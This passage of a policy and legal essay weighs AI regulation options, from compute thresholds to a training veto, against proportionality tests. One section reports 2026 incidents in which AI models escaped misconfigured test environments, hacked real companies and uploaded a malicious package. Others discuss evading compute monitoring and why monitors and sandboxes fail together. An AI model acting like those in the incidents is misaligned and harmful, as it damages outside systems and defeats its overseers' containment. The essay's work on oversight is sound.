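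Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that this requirement falls about threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would take 10²⁵ after about two years at the slower rate, or about fifteen months at the faster one. A legislature that wants to keep covering that capability has to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction brings more developers under the rule.

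Companies can also build a capable model without crossing the training-compute threshold. Ansari lists four methods from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and letting a model use much more computing power on each question. The fourth method needs no extra training, so a rule about training cannot detect it. Some researchers consider the link between training compute and risk too unstable to regulate by, while others defend thresholds as an inexpensive first screen to combine with tests of what the model can do. Ansari sides with the second group, and the suitability step also supports that view, because a screen that catches some dangerous models helps reduce the risk.

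Anthropic's models also support the earlier doubt about a single Pre-Training Project, that companies could keep adding capability after pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The test conditions varied, so the exact differences may not mean much. OpenAI's proposal would base shared limits on how well a model predicts text, so companies could get around it by adding capability after pre-training.

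Option C is less exposed because its threshold is based on a company's spending. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the final training runs are smaller than outsiders had assumed. A company needs it for experiments and for running AI agents that do research. So a threshold based on total spending would probably still cover the leading labs after one based on single training runs no longer did.

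Limits on chips also apply whatever the chips are used for, so they are harder to avoid by shifting work from training to use. But the chips can be hard to find. According to Ansari, newer methods let a developer spread a training run across several sites so that each looks like ordinary computing. This should be easier for smaller runs. backslashN considers Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, if they aren't already. That seems right for agreements meant to stop every dangerous training run. An agreement that only has to slow the largest projects could still work, because those projects need far more computing power than the training run for one finished model.

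### Harm during testing and internal use

In 2026, several companies' AI models broke into real computer systems during testing. In the best-known case, which Amodei cites, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its own models between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the models were connected to the internet because the setup was misconfigured. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta confirmed a similar incident to CNN, and *The Indian Express*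 reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

None of these break-ins required a customer, so a government that controlled only the sale of models could not have prevented them. They show that a model used inside a lab can reach outside systems. Nobody has shown that this leads to a catastrophe, and no reported incident came close to the example's threshold for one. A test of hacking skills gives a model both the tools and the instruction to attack something, so ordinary internal work might be safer, or it might be more dangerous because staff watch it less closely.

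The incidents also complicate the case for testing before deployment, because a government that requires more tests of dangerous capabilities without setting rules for containing the models could lead to more accidents of this kind. The requirement would still pass the suitability step if the tests found enough problems to prevent some harm. But an analyst should count the harm caused by testing accidents against the harm the tests prevent.

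Transparency, option A, works indirectly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies can verify what the companies claim. The evidence is supposed to lead to better policy later, but that depends on companies reporting the incidents that matter, and in the first prominent case the law did not require it. The state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so a break-in that damages only computer systems can fall outside the definition. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California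 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A wider definition would cover such cases with little added burden.

Outside evaluators (option B) would be well placed to find a misconfigured test. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises evaluators from several organizations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would also monitor three measures that Anthropic currently reports about itself: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee and stop its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The first two bear directly on how internal use could lead to harm. There is a little evidence that outsiders with access learn things the public cannot. After seeing confidential material, the evaluation group METR thought Anthropic's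 monitoring was weaker than it had looked from outside. We can only guess whether evaluators would have caught the bad connection in time.

A training veto, option C, could have prevented the incidents if the authority had refused the training runs or made secure test environments a condition of approval. A single national project, option D, would also have to test its models, and its engineers could misconfigure a test as easily as private ones. Centralizing development would help mainly by reducing the number of places where such mistakes can happen, or by paying for better security at the remaining one.

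### Deployment controls

A company that sells access to a model can control its use much more precisely than a regulator can control training. Ansari examined twenty ways to control use. Six monitor it, for example by measuring how much computing power each request takes. Seven verify that the records can be trusted, for example by cryptographically signing the log of an AI agent's actions. The other seven enforce limits, for example by filtering a model's answers, capping the number of requests, isolating the software tools an agent uses, or suspending a customer.

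Ansari rated how close each method is to use, based on academic research and the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. Fifteen methods already have a commercial basis, two could be ready within two or three years, two need more research, and one exists only as a concept. Having a commercial basis doesn't make a method a finished safeguard. For example, companies already publish capability test results, but none of the four can prove those results cryptographically.

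Ansari gave the methods much worse ratings when considering whom each would stop. That depends on the adversary's resources and role. A user sends requests to someone else's service, while a deployer runs the service. The table shows how many of the twenty methods Ansari rated adequate against each type of adversary.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|
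| User of the service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer of the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A state that runs a model on its own hardware can switch off the filters, falsify the records and ignore the suspension policy. Ansari rated seventeen methods inadequate against such a deployer and three partly effective: running the model in a secure hardware enclave that proves what it is running, signing the records of an agent's actions, and capping requests. People who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards trained into it, although a separate filter or an account limit may still work if they don't control the platform.

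These numbers are one researcher's judgments about documents, and nobody tested them by attacking the systems. A second rater checked the readiness scores for seven randomly chosen methods, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The usual agreement statistic was 0.74 or 0.53, depending on how it treats near misses, but seven cases are too few to conclude much from either figure. The check also covered only readiness, while the important result concerns adversaries. Ansari rated the methods one at a time, so a company that combines several might do better than the table suggests. However, the ratings cover only commercial services and leave out models that people run on their own machines, where most of these methods would not work at all.

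The zero in the table supports controls that keep weights from being stolen, or an agreement that the other state joins. It gives much less support to a training license that binds only domestic companies. Supporters of such a license could cite the zero as proof that deployment controls are not enough, and they would have a point about theft. But a state that trains its own model can escape a foreign training license as easily as it escapes a foreign company's filters.

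Ansari's results are of limited use for the misaligned model in the testable sentence. Three-quarters of the ratings against a developer are "not applicable", because most of the methods take effect only when someone else uses the model. In addition, the adversaries in the analysis are people and states, not the AI itself. Some of the same tools could still help inside a lab, especially isolated test environments, limits on what agents may do, and a way to shut them down. But the 2026 incidents show that a lab can wrongly believe it has isolated a model.

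### When one stage can replace another

If a regulator can get the same protection at two stages, it can choose the more convenient one. Ansari tried to work out when this is possible by comparing the twenty methods with a set of hardware controls. Nine have a close counterpart among those controls. Checking who rents a large computing cluster, for instance, resembles checking who sends requests to a finished model. Three others depend on hardware controls. For example, a company cannot reliably restrict a model to certain countries unless it knows where the chips are. One has a counterpart that works in a fundamentally different way, and seven, including filtering a model's answers, have none.

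According to Ansari's conditional substitution principle, a control at one stage gives about as much coverage as its counterpart at the other if two conditions hold. The regulated activity must happen mainly at the controlled stage, and there must be limits on how far more computing power in training can make up for less in use, or the reverse.

Suppose a regulator wants to find groups that are building AI for cyberattacks. If the groups need an enormous training run, checks on the customers of large clusters will find them. If they can instead take a modest model and let it work on each problem for thousands of hours, those checks may miss them. Checks on people who use commercial models can miss a group that retrains a model on its own hardware, because it never has to send a suspicious request.

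The first condition, read strictly, cannot hold for both controls at once, because an activity cannot take place mainly in training and mainly in use. The principle makes more sense as a warning that a control at one stage can substitute for a control at another only while the activity stays at the stage the regulator monitors. Ansari believes that the second condition is already failing, and that devoting more computing power to use is now the dominant way to produce capability at the frontier. The Claude figures support this less than they may seem to, because algorithmic progress and reinforcement learning make training more productive without moving the work out of training.

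Where the conditions fail, Ansari expects hardware-based controls to become more important, because training and use both need chips. This is a reasonable argument for tracking where advanced chips are and what they are being used for, but some of the methods it relies on are not ready. For example, hardware-generated certificates for each of a model's outputs still need years of research. The principle also sets no threshold for how much trading between training and use is too much, so a regulator can use it to decide what to check but not to determine the answer.

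### How long a control on the leaders holds

Licensing leading developers cannot keep a capability scarce once others publish models that have it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models at the start of December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

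If these gaps persist, a filter that keeps criminals from using a leading company's new model for cyberattacks protects the public for perhaps half a year. After that, they can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Half a year may be enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, so the filter helps. It would help much less against a danger that takes many years to prepare for.

Slowing the leaders can also shorten the gap. Suppose a license halves their rate of progress while developers it doesn't cover continue at their current pace. A three-month lead would then disappear in six months. The followers might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders' published research and train on the output of the leaders' models. The lead is also longer than three months if it includes the leaders' stronger unreleased models, and benchmark scores can understate the leaders' advantage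 in practical work.

The gap matters less for the harm in the testable sentence, which concerns what happens inside the country's own labs. An open-weight model from abroad does not change how dangerous a domestic lab's unreleased model is. Such a model becomes relevant if a small domestic company downloads it, improves it and uses it for research without reaching the spending threshold in option C. Today that company would probably have a weaker model than the leaders do, but within a year it could have one as capable as those that now worry regulators.

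### What suitability can exclude

Clear failures at this step are rare. One of the few in German law came in 1980, when the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule that falconers had to pass a shooting test to get a license. Falconers hunt with birds, not guns, so the test did nothing to make them better at falconry.

In AI policy, the nearest equivalent is a control at the wrong stage for its stated harm. If the aim is to prevent accidents during internal use, a rule about what customers may ask a chatbot fails. A rule requiring tests before deployment does little more if the tests come after months of internal use, although it might pass if companies responded by testing earlier. A measure can also fail because it is inconsistent. A government would struggle to defend a license requirement that covers one company's model and exempts an equally capable one merely because its developer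 trained it more efficiently. It would have a better defense if the law let officials add models below the compute threshold, as the AI Act does.

All four of the government's options would probably pass the suitability test, which requires only a plausible contribution to safety. Published plans and incident reports help others notice problems, evaluators can find unsafe practices, a veto can stop a dangerous training run, and a single project leaves fewer places to secure.

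Supporters of a training veto also need to show much more than suitability. A veto that reduced the yearly risk from five in a thousand to four in a thousand would be suitable, but the risk would still be above the limit of one in a thousand. Critics, in turn, are wrong to conclude that a control is useless because it has loopholes. A company that loses the argument about suitability can still have a strong case that a milder control would leave no more loopholes than the license does.

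## Necessity: comparing a central control with less restrictive ones

All four of the government's options pass the suitability step, so the company that wants a training license now has to argue that a milder measure would work equally well. Under the German rule described earlier, that measure must clearly be as effective as the license, intrude less on the rights at stake, and put no greater burden on third parties or the public.

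The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, rejected alternatives on all three grounds in its 2021 pandemic order, which upheld a night-time curfew and the limits on social contact. Masks and distancing were not clearly as effective, because no reliable evidence showed that they cut infections as much as staying apart did, and people might not follow the rules at private gatherings. The court thought that checking those gatherings at night might work as well as a curfew, but it would not have been less intrusive, because officials would have had to enter people's homes. Stricter rules for workplaces would have shifted the burden to third parties.

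Alternatives to a training veto can fail in the same ways. Tests before a model goes on sale come too late for the harm in the testable sentence. If the government monitored everything that lab employees type, it might catch as many dangerous projects as a veto would, but it would invade the employees' privacy. The government could also require hospitals, banks and power companies to protect their systems against rogue AI agents. That may be a good idea anyway, but as a substitute for the veto it would make potential victims pay for protection against a risk that the labs create. Even outside evaluation could fail as an alternative if taxpayers had to pay for it, though charging the labs a fee would solve that problem.

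A critic of licensing who points out that published safety plans are less intrusive also has to show that they would work as well. Novovic argues that recommendations by the European Data Protection Board wrongly leave out effectiveness in a similar way, reducing a three-part test to whether any less intrusive option is conceivable.

American courts may demand less effectiveness from a milder alternative than the German court does. Coenen (2017), in *More Restrictive Alternatives*, imagines a city that bans outdoor political rallies to avoid noise and disorder. A court applying strict scrutiny would probably point to milder rules, such as banning only disorderly rallies, or only those on weeknights or in residential neighborhoods. Coenen thinks the ban would be at risk of being struck down if some of these rules kept the city tolerably quiet. A court that reasoned this way about a ban on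 publishing model weights might accept an alternative that left slightly more risk, which the German court would not have to do.

American courts also fault governments for restricting too little, as in the video-game case. Coenen explains that passing over a broader restriction can suggest that the government is discriminating or does not take its stated aim seriously. Suppose a state banned publishing a model's weights, with the stated aim of preventing cyberattacks, but let the developer sell unfiltered access to anonymous customers. Even if no milder rule would work, a judge might doubt that preventing cyberattacks was the real reason for the ban.

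### Less intrusive or least intrusive

Lawyers disagree about whether the necessity step requires a less intrusive measure or the least intrusive one. In *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025), Anja Dekhuijzen and Paul De Hert describe the debate among legal philosophers as far from settled. EU data protection law uses both tests, according to *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*, an announcement from their research group. The "less intrusive" test applies when a company relies on its legitimate interests to use someone's data, while the "least intrusive" test applies to data minimization, the principle that an organization should use no more data than its purpose requires. In a 2017 checklist for new legislation, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) also tells lawmakers to choose the option that is effective and least intrusive.

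The two versions are logically equivalent. If no equally effective measure is less intrusive than the one the government chose, then the chosen measure is the least intrusive of the equally effective measures, or tied for least. The versions differ in practice because someone has to decide how many alternatives to examine. Option B alone has countless variants. The evaluators could be in the lab every day or twice a week, and they could see all internal messages or only those about safety. A government that had to prove it had chosen the least intrusive variant would never finish comparing them.

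World trade law deals with this by making the complaining country name the alternatives, and the defending government has to answer only those. It can show that an alternative would not reach its chosen level of protection, or that the alternative is not "reasonably available" because it exists only in theory, costs too much or is technically too difficult. Under this rule, a company could not defeat a training veto by proposing that chips certify each output of a model, because that technology still needs years of research.

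The European Court of Human Rights avoids the problem differently. According to the blog Strasbourg Observers (2013), it seldom treats necessity as a separate step and generally counts a milder alternative as one consideration in the overall balance. Judge Lemmens, who objects to the "least restrictive" rule, prefers this approach. But Lavrysen reports that Lemmens was ready to find a violation in the Turkish burial case simply because the authorities had considered no alternative to such egregious measures. A government that set up a single national AI project without considering evaluators or a veto would run a similar risk.

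### Less restrictive for whom

A less restrictive alternative can also spare one interest by burdening another, as the law professor Eugene Volokh points out in *When "less restrictive means" are more restrictive of other interests*. In *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising alcohol prices, partly because the state could have reduced drinking through taxes, minimum prices or limits on how much each person may buy. These measures don't restrict speech, but taxes and minimum prices burden the poor much more than the rich, and a limit on purchases would require the state to track what everyone buys. Volokh does not conclude that the decision was wrong, because burdens on speech may be worse in kind than these other burdens.

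The same thing can happen when a government moves a control from one oversight stage to another. If it replaces training licenses with strict deployment controls, developers can train what they like, but their customers may lose privacy because the developers have to log and screen what millions of people ask. German law deals with this by protecting third parties, such as these customers, from a heavier burden. American law has no separate condition like this, and Volokh asked readers for cases in which courts had addressed the problem.

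An analyst should therefore write down who bears each burden before adding them up. Option D takes away nearly every company's freedom to train the most capable models, but those companies would then have few secrets for an evaluator to see. Someone who cared only about trade secrets might even prefer D to B, which a single total for each option would not show.

### Burden and effectiveness on one chart

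*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* by Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), is the most careful attempt to apply the necessity step to AI. Several of them, including the two lead authors, work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. The article is about how much evaluation a regulator may demand. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models' systemic risks.

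It places every evaluation on a chart with two dimensions, burden and effectiveness. Each method of evaluation forms a curve, because the same method can be cheap and rough or expensive and thorough, depending on choices such as the number of test cases. Each point on a curve is one particular evaluation. The steps of the proportionality test then become operations on the chart:

- An evaluation is suitable if it lies above a minimum level of effectiveness.
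- It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. Economists call the set of points that meet this condition a Pareto frontier.
- Balancing means choosing one point on the frontier.

A measure can therefore be necessary without being the right choice. The frontier usually contains many evaluations, from light to very demanding, and each is necessary only for its own level of effectiveness.

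Effectiveness here means how much the regulator learns about a risk from an evaluation. Mougan and colleagues judge it by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive to changes in a model's performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, is not sensitive. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and its intrusiveness, for example if evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt its deployment. At the balancing step, the regulator should consider how risky the model seems and how large the developer is, since the same requirement is a greater burden on a small company.

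They try this out on one example, the danger that a malicious person will use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing evaluations test for this danger.

| Evaluation | How it tests the model | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws | Low costs for setup and for each run |
| BountyBench | Resembles the work of security experts and covers more kinds of task in an attack | Higher, because several systems have to work together |
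| CyberGym | Covers more flaws, and more varied ones, from discovery to exploitation | Apparently the highest |

HonestCyberEval sets an easier task than a real attack, so a model that fails it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. BountyBench measures a model's abilities on a more gradual scale, and CyberGym provides stronger statistical evidence. Mougan and colleagues conclude that some evaluations in each method are necessary, because neither of the other two methods is as effective at a lower burden. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the more demanding evaluations only if the results were worrying. Mougan and colleagues consider this compatible with the precautionary principle, because the regulator keeps evaluating until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

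The article compares three published methods by reasoned judgment and gives no measured values for their effectiveness or burden, so its claim that all three reach the frontier is plausible but hard to check. The frontier also depends on the model, as the article acknowledges. Models like those that broke into real computer systems in 2026 would probably pass the easy test, so a regulator could reasonably start them on a harder one.

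Mougan and colleagues leave three problems open: how informative an evaluation must be to count as suitable, how to decide when two evaluations are "equally effective", and how to make evaluations cheaper and less intrusive without making them less informative. The second is the hardest, because one evaluation may be more realistic and another more rigorous, and all results are uncertain. A single score would conceal these differences, so Mougan and colleagues want a set of measures, followed by a judgment about whether the remaining differences matter for the risk at hand. If the differences are negligible, the evaluations count as equally effective and only the least burdensome one is necessary.

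The article covers only evaluations. It does not compare whole systems of control, from transparency to a national project, on the same chart. That comparison would be less reliable, because researchers can run two evaluations on the same model and look at the results, but they cannot observe how much each system of control reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Options A to D in numbers

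Even so, the chart helps show what a claim of necessity depends on. The numbers below are invented and represent the share of the risk that each option removes and its total burden, on a scale from 0 to 100. The risk is still the one in the testable sentence, with its limit of one in a thousand per year. Real estimates would be ranges instead of single figures.

| Option | Share of the risk removed | Burden | Meets the limit if the present yearly risk is below |
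|---|---|---|---|
| A: transparency | 20% | 5 | 1.25 in a thousand |
| B: outside evaluators | 50% | 20 | 2 in a thousand |
| C: training veto | 60% | 40 | 2.5 in a thousand |
| D: single national project | 60% | 90 | 2.5 in a thousand |

On these numbers, C removes as much risk as D for less than half the burden, and it does not shift the burden to anyone else. D is therefore off the frontier and is not necessary at any level of protection.

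Supporters of D could object that a single project would also be easier to protect from thieves. That may well be true, but preventing theft isn't part of the stated aim. If the government adds it, it has to assess all four options again, because evaluators and licensing conditions could improve security too.

A, B and C stay on the frontier because each removes more risk than the one before it but imposes a higher burden. Which to choose depends on the level of protection required and the current size of the risk. An option that removes a share *s* of a risk *r* leaves *r* × (1 − *s*), so it meets the limit of 0.001 if *r* is below 0.001 ÷ (1 − *s*). The last column of the table gives the results.

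If the present risk is 1.8 in a thousand, evaluators would reduce it to 0.9 in a thousand, which is below the limit. The veto would reduce it further, to 0.72, but the government has not asked for that. If the present risk is 2.2 in a thousand, evaluators would leave 1.1 and the veto 0.88, so the veto is the only one of the first three options that would meet the limit. If the risk is 3 in a thousand, even the veto would leave 1.2, and the government would need something stronger than any of the four options.

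On these numbers, safety requires a veto only if the present risk is at least 2 and less than 2.5 in a thousand. If the risk is lower, the veto is more than the government needs, and if it is higher, the veto is not enough. A larger risk can just as easily mean that a central control would fail as that it is needed, though people who say that AI is extremely dangerous often treat the danger as an argument for whichever central control they favor.

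Courts would disagree about the case of 1.8 in a thousand. Under the reasoning in the Australian salmon case, the veto fails the necessity test because evaluators reach the level of protection the government announced. Under the German rule, the veto passes and goes on to the balancing step, because it removes 60 percent of the risk and evaluators remove only 50 percent.

The German version also makes the result depend on very small differences. If D removed 61 percent of the risk instead of 60, C would no longer be as effective, and D would pass the necessity step even though it adds 50 points of burden for one point of safety. A court could avoid this by following Mougan and colleagues and treating a negligible difference as no difference. Otherwise, it could reject D only at the balancing step.

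### Several milder controls together

The company can propose several milder controls together, because a combination might match the veto even if no single control does.

The difference between B and C in the example comes from cases in which a lab goes ahead with a dangerous training run despite the evaluators' warning. The company could propose adding two rules to option B. One would require every lab to test and run its most capable models in secure, isolated environments. The other would let the government ask a court to stop a run the evaluators have warned against. Most training runs would still not need permission.

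Suppose these two rules stopped a fifth of the dangerous cases that B misses, and added 10 points of burden. B leaves half the risk, so the package would leave four-fifths of that half, or 40 percent. It would remove 60 percent of the risk, as much as the veto, with a burden of 30 instead of 40. The veto would then fail the necessity step, as D did.

Judges should compare packages for this reason, and some already do. In the dispute over Brazilian tires described below, the European Communities complained that the panel had not assessed its alternatives together. The Appellate Body replied that the panel had.

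But the burdens of a package also add up. The Bundesverfassungsgericht warned that several restrictions, each acceptable by itself, can together intrude more than the constitution allows. If a company keeps adding rules to its alternative until it equals a veto, the result may burden small labs more than a license would. Adding 10 points for the two extra rules assumes that their burden is the same whether or not evaluators are already on site, so the figure may be too high or too low. A lab with evaluators might find it easy to show that its test environment is secure, but it might also have to answer the same questions from several sets of officials.

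### Controls that support each other

The government can also rely on packages of controls, arguing that one control is necessary because the others work badly without it. The WTO Appellate Body accepted this kind of argument in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007).

A retreaded tire is a used tire with a new outer layer, and it wears out sooner than a new one. Old tires catch fire, and mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria breed in them. Brazil wanted to reduce these risks as far as possible, so it banned imports of retreaded tires. It also banned imports of used tires and required companies that made or imported new tires to dispose of five waste tires for every four new ones. With both bans in place, Brazilian retreaders had to meet the demand for retreads themselves, in principle with tires already used in Brazil, so some of those tires were used again.

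The European Communities challenged Brazil's ban on retreaded tires and proposed several alternatives. Some were improvements to the rest of Brazil's policy, such as better enforcement of the ban on used tires and of the disposal rules. The Appellate Body held that these were not real alternatives because they were already part of the same strategy, and replacing one part with another would weaken the whole by "reducing the synergies between its components". Other proposals, such as burying or burning the tires, had risks of their own, and recycling was so expensive that it could handle only a limited number.

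Brazil did not have to estimate how much its import ban would reduce the number of waste tires. The Appellate Body accepted qualitative reasoning from tested assumptions, though it thought figures would have strengthened the case. It also acknowledged that when several measures interact, it may be hard at first to isolate what each contributes. But a measure as restrictive as an import ban must make a material contribution to its aim, not just a marginal one.

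Brazil lost the case anyway. It had let in retreaded tires from other members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and its courts had let domestic companies import used tires. Neither exception was related to reducing waste, so Brazil had applied the ban in a discriminatory way.

A government defending a training veto could argue along the same lines. Evaluators give the authority the information it needs to decide whether to refuse a run. The possibility that the authority might refuse the next run gives labs a reason to answer the evaluators' questions and fix the problems the evaluators find. So even a rarely used veto could prevent a lot of harm.

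The German court upheld the curfew on similar grounds. The curfew's main purpose was to make people comply with the limits on private gatherings, which were hard to enforce behind closed doors. The court asked whether the legislature could have protected life and health without the curfew. That question is also useful for AI. Option C without the veto is option B, so comparing B and C already shows what the veto contributes, as long as the estimate for C includes the veto's effect on how labs treat the evaluators.

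Without that question, a government can use the argument about synergies to defend almost any measure. It could write every milder control into its plan and then reject each as an alternative because it complements the central one. A later WTO dispute suggests that this does not always work. Australia requires tobacco companies to use uniform packaging, and several countries proposed a higher minimum purchase age or higher taxes instead. According to the US FDA, the panel again reasoned that replacing one element of a comprehensive policy with another may weaken the policy.

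But in 2020 the Appellate Body held that the panel should not have dismissed the two proposals as less effective than the packaging rules (Stewart 2020, *WTO Appellate Body Issues Reports on Australia’s Plain Packaging Requirements*). The panel had itself found that each could make a meaningful contribution, according to the WTO's one-page case summary, *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*. Australia won only because the proposals would not have restricted trade any less. A government that relies on synergies should therefore explain how the parts of its policy depend on each other, not merely list them.

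### Controls that fail together

The calculation for a package of milder controls assumed that the added rules would stop some of the cases the evaluators miss. They will not do so if all the controls tend to fail in the same situations.

A lab might have three controls: software that monitors the model, an isolated test environment, and outside evaluators. If each fails in one dangerous episode out of ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one dangerous episode out of a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

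Now suppose that half of each control's failures have a common cause, such as a mistaken belief throughout the lab that a system has no connection to the internet. This cause is present in 5 percent of the episodes, and it defeats all three controls. In the other 95 percent, each control fails independently about 5.3 percent of the time, so its overall failure rate is still one in ten. The chance that all three fail is now:

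0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

All three controls then fail together in one episode in twenty, fifty times as often as if their failures were independent, although each control is as reliable as before. Even if the common cause were present in only 1 percent of episodes, all three would fail together about eleven times as often as with independent failures.

The example is realistic in one respect, because an evaluator who relied on the testers' description of Anthropic's misconfigured tests could have made the same mistake as the testers. Labs also learn from each other, so a flaw in a popular monitoring method could affect many of them at once.

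Failures of this kind could change the result of the calculation above in the veto's favor. If the extra rules fail mostly where the evaluators also fail, they might stop only a twentieth, rather than a fifth, of the cases that B misses. The package would then remove 52.5 percent of the risk instead of matching the veto's 60 percent.

However, the government has to apply the same correction to its own proposal. The authority in option C gets much of its information from the evaluators, so when they overlook a danger, it has little reason to refuse the run. The estimate of 60 percent is too high if it treats the authority as an independent check. A mistake by the authority can also let the same danger through at every lab, while labs that use different methods may not all overlook it. The veto would add more protection if the authority had other sources of information, such as confidential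 reports from lab employees or its own records of where the largest chip clusters are running.

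## When nobody knows how well the controls work

The comparison of options A to D gave each option a single figure for how much of the risk it removes, but nobody could estimate those figures with any confidence. No country appears to have given an authority a general veto over AI training or put all its most capable models into one national project. Experts therefore face deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model for calculating them.

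Suppose a government asks a panel of experts about the training veto and the single national project, and the experts answer with ranges. These numbers are invented too.

| Option | Share of the risk removed | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| C: training veto | 30–80% | 40 |
| D: single national project | 20–90% | 90 |

The government chooses D, the project, and a company that wants to keep training its own models sues. It argues that C, the veto, would protect the public just as well for less than half the burden. The company may be right. The veto is far better if it removes 80 percent of the risk and the project only 20, but far worse if it removes 30 percent and the project 90. The experts can't say which case is closer to the truth.

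The case then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that says which side loses when the evidence does not settle a question:

- If the company must clearly establish that C is at least as effective as D, the company loses, because D might be better by up to 60 points. The national project passes the necessity step.
- If the government must prove that C is less effective than D, the government loses, because C might be better by up to 60 points. The national project fails.

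Each rule also allows more than its supporters may want. If the government wins because the company could not prove its point, it might also have won with a measure far harsher than a national project. Under the opposite rule, a company that wins because the government could not prove its point could next challenge the veto by citing outside evaluators as a less restrictive alternative, and then challenge the evaluators by citing published safety plans.

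### Asking experts about the difference

The 60-point figure combines the best case for the veto with the worst case for the national project. That makes sense only if the veto could work very well in the same circumstances where the national project works badly. Often it couldn't, because how well each one works depends on the same unknown.

Suppose the main unknown is how well anyone can tell that a model is misaligned before it does harm. The licensing authority needs this ability to know which training runs to refuse, and the national project's board needs it to know which runs to approve. Let *u* stand for the ability, from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent), and suppose that:

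- C removes 30 + 50*u* percent of the risk;
- D removes 20 + 70*u* percent of the risk.

These formulas give exactly the ranges in the table. D depends more on *u* because a single project relies on one organization's judgment. If detection is poor, rival labs with different methods may notice something the project would overlook, but if it is good, the project can apply the best method to every model. Subtracting C's formula from D's gives −10 + 20*u* points, so D's advantage over C ranges from −10 to +10 instead of from −60 to +60.

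Suppose two experts disagree about *u*. The pessimist puts it at 0.2, so the veto removes 40 percent of the risk and the project 34 percent. The optimist puts it at 0.9, which raises those figures to 75 and 83 percent. The experts differ by 35 points on the veto and 49 on the project, but by only 14 on the difference between the two, because the pessimist favors the veto by 6 points and the optimist favors the project by 8. A judge who heard only their separate estimates of each option would overestimate how much they disagree about the comparison.

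Courts and agencies should therefore ask experts about the difference directly. For example, they could ask whether the national project would also fail in the situations where the veto fails. An expert may be able to answer that without knowing how often those situations arise.

The smaller range still includes zero, so the burden of proof still decides whether D passes. But much less now depends on it, because D adds at most 10 points of protection while adding 50 points of burden. A court might call so small a gain in protection negligible and reject D whoever has the burden of proof, though many people would disagree when a catastrophe is at stake.

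The government's chosen level of protection can narrow the dispute further. If the present risk is 2 in a thousand per year, an option has to remove half of it to reach the limit of one in a thousand. The veto does so once *u* reaches 0.4, and the project once *u* reaches about 0.43, so whenever the project reaches the limit, the veto does too. If the risk is 3 in a thousand, an option has to remove two-thirds of it, and only the project reaches the limit when *u* is between about 0.67 and 0.73. At 6 in a thousand, the veto never reaches the limit, while the project does if *u* is above about 0.9.

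Under these formulas, a national project is most useful when the danger is very large and detection works very well. Many people who favor such a project, however, believe that the danger is large and detection works badly. They could reply that a single project would slow down when it could not tell whether its models were safe, whereas competing labs would not. If so, D would do better than the formula implies when *u* is low. Because this is a definite claim about how the project would behave, experts can argue about it more productively than about whether D removes 20 or 90 percent of the risk.

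Some unknowns affect only one option. The government might run its project incompetently, or the licensing authority might give in to the companies it licenses. Each of these unknowns again widens the range of possible differences between the options, so the experts should say which unknowns the options share.

Two options are easiest to compare when one includes the other. Option C adds a veto to option B's outside evaluators, so it can't do worse than B unless the veto itself does harm, perhaps by giving labs a reason to hide things. To show that C is better, the government only has to show that the veto would sometimes stop a dangerous run that the evaluators' warning would not. The national project is harder to defend because it replaces many labs and their outside regulator, and may lose some of the protection they gave.

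### Testing or closing schools in Germany

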